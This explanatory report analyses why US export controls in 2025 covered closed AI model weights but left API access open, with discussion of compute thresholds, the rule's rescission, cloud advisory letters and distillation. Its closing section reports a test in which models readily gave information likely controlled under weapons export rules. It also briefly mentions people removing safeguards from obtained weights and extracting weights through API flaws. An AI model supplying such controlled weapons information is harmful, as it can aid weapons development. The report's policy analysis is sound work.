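# Why US export controls covered AI model weights but left remote access to models open

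## What export controls regulate and four ways a model's abilities can cross a border

Export controls are government rules on what goods, software and technical knowledge people may send out of the country, to whom and for what purpose. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses, added the weights of certain advanced AI models to its control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The entry covered only closed-weight models, those whose developers have not published the weights. A laboratory generally needed a licence to send a copy of such a model to a server abroad, but it needed none to answer millions of queries from abroad using a copy kept in the US.

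The difference had little practical effect. BIS gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS then told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May 2025. But the entry on weights stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

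*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 BIS directed the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that two weeks later the Commerce Secretary waived the licence requirement for a list of trusted users of Mythos 5. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence for advanced chips bound for foreign data centres that supply computing power in bulk to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The same rule rescinded the January 2025 controls and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), removed the list entry for model weights.

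### Items, movements and licences

American export control rests on several statutes, including the Arms Export Control Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), a briefing for Congress. The State Department regulates weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes ECRA as the main authority for controlling "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. Under ECRA, BIS issues detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on licence applications and penalises violations.

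In the statement of policy that follows the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, Congress told the government to use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact, and only as needed to restrict exports of items that would add significantly to another country's military potential or to serve foreign policy. In the same passage, Congress tied national security to American leadership in science and technology, and that leadership to firms that can compete in world markets. Both parts of this policy apply to a frontier model with paying users all over the world.

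BIS mostly controls *items*, which are commodities, software or technology. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, whether on paper or in a file. Services are not items, but BIS does have some power over what Americans do as well as what they send. Without a licence, they may not perform a contract or service that they know will support certain weapons programmes or the military intelligence bodies of certain countries. In other cases, an export lawyer usually begins by looking for an item and asking whether it has moved.

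An item can move in three ways. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes sending a file over the internet. A *reexport* takes the item from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use inside a single foreign country, and the item itself may stay where it is. BIS's regulatory definition of "export" also includes the "deemed export". Someone who reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

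American jurisdiction also extends beyond the border. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to everything in the United States, American-origin items anywhere, foreign products with more than a small share of controlled American content (usually 10 or 25 per cent by value, depending on the destination), and some foreign products made with American technology. The last category matters for AI because it includes advanced chips from foreign factories. The EAR do not cover published information, published software or the results of fundamental research.

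Not everything that falls under the EAR needs a licence. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead unless a provision expressly requires permission. Whether a licence is required depends on five facts: how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and what else the exporter is doing to help. BIS builds ten prohibitions from these facts, and most of the argument about AI models concerns two kinds.

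One kind of control applies to the item. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the reasons for controlling it. The exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether the item needs a licence for its destination. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, and the short-lived entry for model weights was 4E091. Items not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a licence.

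The other kind of control applies to the use or the user. An exporter may not knowingly send anything under the EAR, listed or unlisted, to a forbidden end use or to certain named organisations, many of them on BIS's Entity List. Under some of these provisions, BIS can also write to a single company to say that particular transactions need a licence, without public rulemaking. Unlike an item control, an end-use control doesn't require anyone to have described the dangerous item in advance, so it can cover an ordinary item going to a prohibited use or user. But it depends heavily on what the exporter knows.

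A licence requirement also falls short of a ban. Licence exceptions let whole classes of shipment through on stated conditions, though nearly all of them lift only the item-based prohibitions. For shipments that no exception covers, BIS announces whether it will presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. This review policy can matter more than the requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but exporters still had to apply. Sellers of Nvidia's H200 had to show, among other things, that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product.

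Violating export controls can bring large penalties. A February 2026 entry in BIS's *News and Updates* records that Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to a customer on the Entity List without a licence. The company had shipped them to South Korea for assembly and from there to China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows.

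### The four cases

These rules suit a machine tool or a blueprint, but with an AI model it is harder to say what the exporter is exporting. Hoefer asks whether it is the weights, the act of inference (running the model to get an answer) or the capability itself. Much public argument shifts between the three, so the four cases below treat them separately.

| Case | Example | What crosses a border | What stays put |
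|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | A laboratory copies a model's weights from Virginia to a server in Seoul | The whole model, as a file | The laboratory's original |
| Remote model access | A user in Seoul queries a model that runs in Virginia | Questions in, answers out | The weights and the chips |
| Remote compute access | A Chinese firm rents chips in a Malaysian data centre | The firm's code and data in, its results out | The chips |
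| A single answer | An engineer emails one of a model's answers abroad | One piece of text | The weights, the chips and the account that produced it |

**The copy in Seoul** fits the terms of export control almost exactly. Sending the file there from the United States is an export, sending it on to Tokyo would be a reexport, and handing it to another company in Seoul would be an in-country transfer. The first step is an export even if the laboratory owns the server in Seoul, because the definition depends on transmission, not on a change of owner. Once somebody else has the file, they can run the model, retrain it or copy it again, and the laboratory has no technical means of recalling it.

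Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that since 2016 BIS has not treated sending or storing unclassified technology or software as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, meets set security standards and is not deliberately stored in an arms-embargoed country. The export happens when someone hands over the means of access. Under that wording, an encrypted backup of the weights in Seoul would probably not be an export, but a working copy would be, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

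**A user in Seoul who queries a model hosted in Virginia** gets much of the model's benefit without receiving the file that contains its weights. The provider receives every request, and it can refuse one, limit the number or close the account. It can also switch the model off for everybody, which a developer cannot do to a copy on somebody else's server. Anthropic did this with both models in June 2026 because it could not reliably screen its users by nationality.

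Export control law fits remote access poorly. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS has not historically regulated "mere remote access" to an item's capabilities in any broad way. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the difficulty as one of possession, because the weights never leave American territory and what crosses the border is access to a capability. The June order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, which makes sense only if using a model can be a deemed export, and Reddie regards the authority for that reading as open to debate. Some firms also build their own products on a developer's API, the interface through which another program sends requests to a model, so the person in Seoul may be a customer of one of those firms rather than of the developer.

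A model's abilities can also cross a border through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers and so reproduces some of its abilities without access to its weights. Hoefer mentions a report that the June order arose partly from worry that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. The report relied on one source, and Anthropic said that the government had never raised the matter. The report is weak evidence of officials' motives, but distillation does make it hard to draw a clear line between holding a model and using one.

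**The Chinese firm that rents chips in Malaysia** is easy to confuse with the user in Seoul, because people call both arrangements "the cloud". The user in Seoul is using someone else's model, while the firm gets American processing power indirectly, through the rented chips. It brings its own code and data, or an open model it has downloaded, and may leave with a newly trained model that no American laboratory has had access to. Renting chips can also make stolen weights usable, since they are of little use without chips to run them.

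Remote rental of computing power grew as Washington tightened its controls on chip sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, with data centres that sold the computing power back into China. BIS's older guidance seemed to allow this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its statement that a provider of computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The November 2026 rule controls the rental through the hardware, by making large-scale computing for such companies a restricted end use of the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need authorisation if the data centre changes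 how it uses them.

The two cloud cases can overlap. WilmerHale reads the chip rule as covering a data centre whose direct customer raises no concern but provides AI models to a company from an arms-embargoed country. The rule might therefore apply if an American laboratory used rented chips in Malaysia to serve its model to a Chinese company, even if the laboratory transferred no weights.

**The emailed answer** is the smallest of the four, and universities have long warned their staff about it. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* lists email, telephone calls and posting on the internet among the ways to export technology. Whether the EAR apply depends on the answer's content. A summary of a novel is not technology, so the EAR do not apply. An answer that gives unpublished details someone needs to produce a controlled item may well need a licence, and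 the definition does not distinguish between text written by a person and text written by a model. The engineer is the likely exporter. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS advised in 2009 that a company supplying computing capacity was not the exporter of data that its customer produced with that capacity and then sent abroad. The opinion dealt with rented computing and predates chatbots, so it is only an analogy.

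The user in Seoul also receives answers. If one of them contained the same unpublished production details as the engineer's email, those details would also have gone from Virginia to Korea, even though the weights never left the United States. The engineer read the text before sending it, but a provider that answers millions of queries sends its replies automatically and often knows little about who is reading them.

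## What the January 2025 rule controlled and what it left alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on its control list through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule's 41 pages deal with chips. BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but it eased the requirement for 18 close allies, kept it strict for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and capped imports for all other countries. Under ordinary licences, each country subject to the cap could import up to 790 million units of BIS's measure of processing power between 2025 and 2027. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million units with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap was roughly 49,000 H100s. Data-centre operators that BIS had vetted could get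 more.

The control on weights took up less of the rule than the control on chips, but it was newer. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it "first-of-its-kind". BIS saw chips and weights as two routes to a frontier model. A hostile government could train its own model with thousands of advanced chips or obtain the weights of an existing one, so blocking only one route would have achieved little.

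### Why BIS wanted to control weights

BIS began with how people might use future models, relying on a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could support advanced military and intelligence work, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, and could make weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to develop. For example, BIS said a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences might supply protocols and troubleshooting help that would let untrained people design and produce a weapon cheaply. The Department of Homeland Security had expressed a similar worry in April 2024 about both states and non-state groups. BIS based these concerns on government assessments and cited no case in which a model had helped anyone build such a weapon.

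These fears alone don't explain why BIS controlled weights but not remote access, because a chatbot could give the same dangerous help. BIS also argued that someone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards developers build in to stop a chatbot or an API from completing certain dangerous tasks. The weights are also easy to copy. BIS warned that a terrorist organisation that obtained them once could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that nobody could easily stop further copies from spreading. Controlling the other parts of a model would offer less protection, because developers often publish their designs and code, and rivals can reverse-engineer them more easily than they can train new weights.

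### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters", meaning the weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations", unless an exclusion applied. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

A developer had to count a model's whole training history, including any fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), but not the work of collecting and curating data. BIS showed the arithmetic for a very simple network with *N* parameters. To process one piece of training data, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, 4*N*. Each piece of data therefore costs 6*N* operations, and a dataset of *D* pieces costs

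6 × *N* × *D*.

By this formula, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion pieces of text would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. Training it on half as much text would take 6 × 10²⁵, which is below it. Real models are more complicated, and BIS expected developers to count the operations in every relevant layer.

BIS anticipated that a developer might try to keep the count down by having a large model write the training data for a small one. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too.

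This provision comes close to covering distillation. Suppose a laboratory spends 10²⁵ operations training a model mostly on the answers of a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The rule would count both amounts, so the new model's total would exceed 2 × 10²⁶ and it could fall under 4E091, even though its developer never saw the closed model's weights. But the control would apply only to exports of the new model, after the copying was over, and the developer could avoid it by publishing the weights. The developer would also need to know how many operations the closed model's training took to calculate the total, and the closed model's owner might never have disclosed that number.

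The entry left out every model with published weights, whatever its size. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open models, which small research groups could use to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could use to build products such as translation tools. BIS described this as its judgement "for now" and said the government would keep watching the risks.

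People who adapted an open model privately had an allowance as well. The new version stayed outside the entry unless the extra training came to more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (In its explanation of the rule BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the list entry itself has 2.5.)

BIS also excluded closed models that it considered less powerful than the best open model, since there was little reason to steal a model worse than one anyone could download. Exporters had to estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open one on a range of common benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. BIS added that this threshold should not fall as methods improved, so it could only rise as better open models were released. The open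 model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have lifted US export controls from some American models by publishing a strong enough model of its own.

Three hypothetical models illustrate how the parts of the rule work together. Suppose model A is the best open model in the world, and using published methods to train a model that matches it takes as many operations as training A did.

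| Model | Training operations | Weights | Controlled under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁶ | Published | No, because publication excludes it |
| B | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Closed | No, because matching A takes more operations than B used |
| C | 3 × 10²⁶ | Closed | Yes |

If A's developer had kept its weights secret and no comparable open model existed, all three would have been controlled.

Suppose a company gives A some extra training and keeps the result private. If the extra training takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of A's original training, the new model is clearly within the allowance. If it takes 6 × 10²⁵, the answer is unclear, because the entry's wording allows two readings of "25 per cent of the training operations". If BIS meant a quarter of A's original training, the limit is 5 × 10²⁵ and the new model would be controlled. If it meant a quarter of the new model's total, including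 the extra training, the limit is 6.5 × 10²⁵ and the new model would not be controlled.

### Who needed a licence

Anyone exporting covered weights needed a licence for every destination, unless an exception applied. BIS would presume denial if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allied places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Poland, India and Israel were not on the list. BIS's explanation of the rule is inconsistent, with a presumption of denial for every application in one passage and a presumption of approval for the allied places in another. The regulation itself, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces without the control list, sets a presumption of denial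 only for recipients from outside the group.

BIS created a licence exception that would have covered most exports to allied companies. A company could receive covered weights without a licence if both it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in the United States or an allied place, and it could keep them in any country except Macau and the arms-embargoed ones. An American laboratory could therefore have copied its model to its own server in Seoul or Brazil. It would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company, even one whose server was in Seoul, and BIS would have presumed denial.

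The exception had strict security conditions. The facility had to meet the US government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an independent assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The weights had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. The operator also had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

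Giving foreign staff inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". BIS waived the new licence requirement for such access by "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or an allied place. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could therefore work with the weights, but a visiting researcher from India might have needed a licence.

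BIS also claimed authority over some models that had never been in the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule for weights, covered weights fell under American export law if the data centre that produced them, or a major component of it such as a server, was American-controlled computing hardware of the listed types. A French laboratory that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France would have had to consider American law before sending the weights to a customer in India, even if it had later modified the model on other hardware. The claim was potentially very broad, because BIS believed that no one could train a model of that size without advanced chips and had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

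The rule warned cloud companies because a customer that rents chips to train a model owns the resulting weights and can send them anywhere. BIS added a "red flag", its term for a sign that a transaction may lead to a violation. It applied to any cloud provider that helped to train a covered model for a company headquartered outside the allied group, including an American subsidiary of such a company. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for any required licence or tell the customer to get one. If the provider ignored the red flag and the customer exported the weights illegally, BIS might accuse the provider of aiding and abetting.

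This was a warning about what might happen to the weights after training. BIS went further with companies that received chips under the new exception or as vetted data-centre operators. They had to agree to get permission before renting out those chips to train covered models for companies from outside the allied group. The rule therefore regulated one kind of remote service, training, through conditions on the hardware, out of concern that it would produce a new set of weights.

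### API access and models hosted abroad

BIS knew that people abroad could use a frontier model without having its weights, and it chose not to restrict that use. It explained that controls on the physical location of weights and large chip clusters would allow "continued global access" to even the most advanced models, including through user applications and APIs, and said that the rule "imposes no new restrictions" on these. It later described this access as an advantage, since people around the world could benefit from the models while the control on weights reduced the danger.

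The regulation itself mentions API access among the conditions for vetted data-centre operators, under "Acceptable Use Policies" in AGORA's copy. Offering API access to AI models, or renting out chips for inference, was "not prohibited", and would be prohibited only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. In effect, BIS promised these operators that it would not restrict queries to a data centre in Brazil more tightly than queries to one in Virginia.

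BIS said only that there were no *new* restrictions on API access. The older ones stayed in place, including the prohibitions on helping certain weapons programmes. Vetted operators also had to make sure that nobody used their controlled items to support Chinese military or intelligence bodies. BIS did not explain in either of its passages on APIs why, legally, answering a foreign user's query was not an export. It added only one term, "model weights", to the general definitions in the regulations, and it did not define API access.

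Hosting a model abroad, however, meant exporting its weights, as when a provider moved a copy from Virginia to São Paulo to give users there faster answers. BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and the exception for American and allied companies allowed this. Vetted operators could store covered weights outside the allied group only in facilities that American or allied companies owned or ran, and never in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

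The security conditions for such sites even included an API among the protections. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, the operator had to work out how much data it needed to send and cap the rate accordingly. If the weights could still leak out within six months at that rate, the operator had to restrict access to "a narrow, well-defined API", such as one for inference or fine-tuning, and secure it against attempts to extract the model. A model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, which an interface sending about 63 kilobytes a second could transmit in six months. A busy chatbot service may well send more than that. BIS wanted a barrier that would let answers through without releasing the weights, so it did not assume that remote access was harmless.

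### Whether 10²⁶ operations was the right line

BIS chose to count operations partly because developers fix a computing budget before they start training, so they would know in advance whether a model would be covered. BIS also pointed to research showing that, for a given model design, more computing power goes with better performance. It called the count a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

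BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered their own, so controlling them would have come too late. It described models trained with 10²⁶ operations as "the next generation" and expected them to make dangerous activities significantly easier. That description suggests BIS thought no finished model had yet reached the threshold, although it said so explicitly only about open-weight models.

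At the time, researchers worried that a fixed computing-power threshold would soon cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed such thresholds, including the Diffusion Rule's, by the end of 2028. The research organisation Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Both forecasts assume that developers will keep using more computing power for each new generation of models.

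Some of the most capable models soon broke that pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to pre-train GPT-5 than the model before it. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate shows that a better model need not come from a bigger first stage. It doesn't show that GPT-5's total under BIS's rule would have been lower, because BIS also counted later training.

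In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 added in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* that many of them had used far fewer. If BIS had kept and enforced 4E091 as written, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models abroad without a licence under that entry. It is not clear from "most" whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June 2026 order, were among them.

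Kaplan was arguing against a different limit, an industry-wide bound on pre-training loss proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and getting scores, can make a model much more capable without changing that measure. A limit on pre-training loss would have applied to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its later, more capable model o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability, where o3 scored 149.

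BIS's measure was somewhat harder to evade because it included reinforcement learning in the total, but it had a similar weakness. BIS did not control smaller models, on the ground that foreign developers already had models of that size. This reasoning works only if models of the same size are about equally dangerous. A 2026 model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations may be far more capable than a 2024 model with the same total, so foreign access to the older model doesn't justify leaving the newer one uncontrolled.

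The exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open one has the same problem. BIS described it as a test of how powerful a model is, but the entry compares numbers of operations. Model B in the table was not controlled because it used fewer operations than anyone would need to match A by published methods. If B's developer had a better, secret method, B could be more capable than A and still not be controlled. BIS itself observed that closed developers had proprietary methods that got more capability from the same computing power.

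*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had recommended that regulators use a compute threshold to pick out models that might be risky, then require notification, testing and risk assessment, and use the results to help choose precautions. BIS instead made the threshold itself trigger a worldwide licence requirement. It used benchmarks only to help exclude models above the threshold, so a dangerous model below it would have stayed outside the entry however well it performed.

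### Non-enforcement in May 2025, rescission in November 2026

The Diffusion Rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication, and BIS asked for comments afterwards. BIS could do this because ECRA exempts export rules from the usual duty to consult the public first. The docket records 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). They cover the whole rule, including chips, so the total does not measure opinion on the weights control.

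The loudest complaints were about chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia, AMD and some of the more than 100 countries the rule sorted into tiers opposed it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected that the rule had made dozens of countries second-tier partners.

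On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start and before the comment period had closed, BIS announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule and that it planned to rescind and replace it. Many people took this to mean that the rule had already been rescinded. ABC News, for example, reported that the Commerce Department "has rescinded" it. The department's own wording encouraged the mistake. Its press release had "Announces Rescission" in the title, and the web version said the department had "announced" a rescission, although the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

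Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look into the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, found that the Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until the Commerce Department finishes rescinding it. The department had told GAO that the rescission was not final and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

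For a year and a half, an American laboratory that sent covered weights abroad without a licence or an exception would have broken a regulation that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips "formalizes the rescission" of the Diffusion Rule, the law firm A&O Shearman writes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS released the text on 16 November and scheduled it to be published and take effect on 19 November. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS noted in the text that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

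## Why querying a model was not treated as an export

BIS promised in the Diffusion Rule to put no new restrictions on API access, but it did not explain why answering a foreign user's query was not already an export. The explanation has to come from the general definitions in the EAR and from letters that BIS had sent to cloud companies since 2009. Together they support an argument in four steps:

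1. A person exports something only by sending an item out of the country, or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it.
2. A release has to reveal the technology. The possibility of getting at it is not enough.
3. Someone who queries a hosted model sees its answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code.
4. The provider is therefore selling a service, and BIS had told cloud companies that such services were outside the EAR.

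None of these steps depends on the Diffusion Rule, so they survived its rescission in November 2026.

### What counts as a release

BIS's *Part 734* defines a release inside the United States as a deemed export only if the recipient is a foreign person. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a laboratory can show its weights to a green-card holder in San Francisco without exporting anything. Under a matching rule for releases abroad, someone in Seoul who reveals controlled technology to a Brazilian is normally reexporting it to Brazil.

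A release can happen through a spoken or written exchange, or through an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS put the definition in this form in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which explains that an inspection must actually reveal the technology. Someone who briefly sees a machine hasn't necessarily learned how to build one. BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

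Three commenters asked BIS to make this clearer in the regulation itself. BIS declined, saying the intent was already clear and more words would only complicate the text. The phrase about potential access therefore appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. The regulation uses only the verb "reveals", which a later administration could try to read more broadly.

BIS also decided that when someone uses a password to get controlled technology, that person is responsible for the release. If a hacker breaks into a company's database, the company is responsible only if it conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen. But anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unlicensed release needs the same permission as for handing over the technology.

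The regulations cover information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. An API key, the code that a customer's program sends with each request, resembles a password, but an ordinary one probably falls outside that definition. It lets its holder query the model but does not open the file of weights. If a customer used a flaw in the API to extract the weights, the customer would have caused a release.

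The December 2024 version of a provision on "software keys" is more awkward for providers. It gives a key that lets a customer use software or hardware the same classification as the product. An API key lets a customer use a model, so a government lawyer could argue that sending the key to Seoul requires any licence that sending the model there would. But the provision covers software and hardware, while BIS listed weights as technology (the E in 4E091). The provision also seems to be meant for a key that accompanies an exported product, since it refers to the "initial export" of the two together, whereas the provider of a hosted model exports no product for the key to unlock.

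### What the user in Seoul receives

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who queries a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model's technology.

The answer's text does leave the United States, but it is an item under the EAR only if it contains "technology", and most answers don't. The user's nationality doesn't matter either. If a Korean tourist sends the same prompt from a hotel in Virginia, the provider reveals no more of the model to her than if she were at home, so there is no deemed export.

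The view that access is a service comes from three BIS advisory letters to companies about cloud computing. In the first, about rented computing, BIS (2009) concluded that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, since its service was not subject to the EAR. The second letter, which BIS dates to January 2011 and lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dealt with a provider's foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that the provider needed no deemed-export licences for them, because it was not the exporter of its customers' technology. The third letter, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned an online store whose customers used software in the cloud without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, since the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed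 data back. BIS applied this reasoning even to encryption software that it restricted for some foreign governments.

The 2014 letter fits a hosted model better than the 2009 one. The customers in 2009 ran applications that the provider couldn't see, whereas an AI company supplies the model and receives every request. The 2014 letter covers a seller's own software, but BIS described that software as processing data the user had sent, and a model can also give users information they never had. BIS allowed for this possibility when it wrote that there "may be export of technology" even when no software was exported. A provider can therefore cite the letters to show that a query does not export the model, but the letters offer much less protection for what the answer contains.

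BIS also limited the letters to the facts they described. It warned in 2009 that any deviation from those facts might change the company's obligations, and that the Treasury Department might require a separate licence for some destinations. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only one of the main export agencies to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

The reasoning had critics from the start. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the 2009 logic somewhat at odds with normal export concepts, and Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the first two letters put the burden of compliance on the user instead of the provider. That works badly if the user is abroad. BIS reasoned that a foreign customer who takes data out of an American cloud gets the main benefit but cannot be the "exporter", because an exporter has to be in the United States. The provider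 was not the exporter either, so in that situation controlled data could leave the country without anyone being the exporter.

### Distillation and object code

One objection is that a model's answers can reveal the technology even if users see nothing else. If a rival can train a copy of the model on those answers, perhaps giving the rival access amounts to releasing the model. Harvard Law Review expected the Commerce Department to argue this in defence of its June 2026 order, and responded with a comparison to ordinary software.

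Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. People mostly can't read object code, but a skilled engineer can work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the source code. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports, so a company may give a compiled program to a foreign person in the United States without this counting as a release of the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a query one.

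The case for model access is in some ways even stronger, because an API key gives a person only what the model produces, whereas someone with object code has the program itself. Distillation produces a new model that behaves similarly but has different weights, so even a successful copier may never learn the original ones.

But the comparison is limited, because the exclusion for object code applies only to releases to foreign persons. A company that emails a compiled program to Seoul has still exported software, so for the user in Seoul, the provider has to rely on the simpler point that no copy of the model leaves Virginia in any form. BIS also chose to write the exclusion explicitly, and it has written nothing similar for the answers of AI models.

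The government could also argue that distillation is sometimes more than a possibility, because a rival that has trained a working model on millions of collected answers has obtained something real. But it's difficult to identify what technology the provider revealed, since it didn't release the weights and "the ability to write good code" is hard to describe as information. BIS seems not to have regarded distillation as a release in 2025, since its Diffusion Rule could restrict exports of the copied model but not the queries used to make it.

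### When an answer is itself technology

Another objection is that some answers are themselves technology, because they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the provider sends them to the user. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, applies this argument to answers that might help an adversary carry out cyberattacks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for it and reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, which put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers without trying to bypass their safeguards. The institute, working with an expert on weapons export rules, concluded that every model gave information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. The test is good evidence that models can produce controlled information, but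 only indirect evidence about dual-use technology, because it used the State Department's rules for weapons rather than the EAR. Also, nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct.

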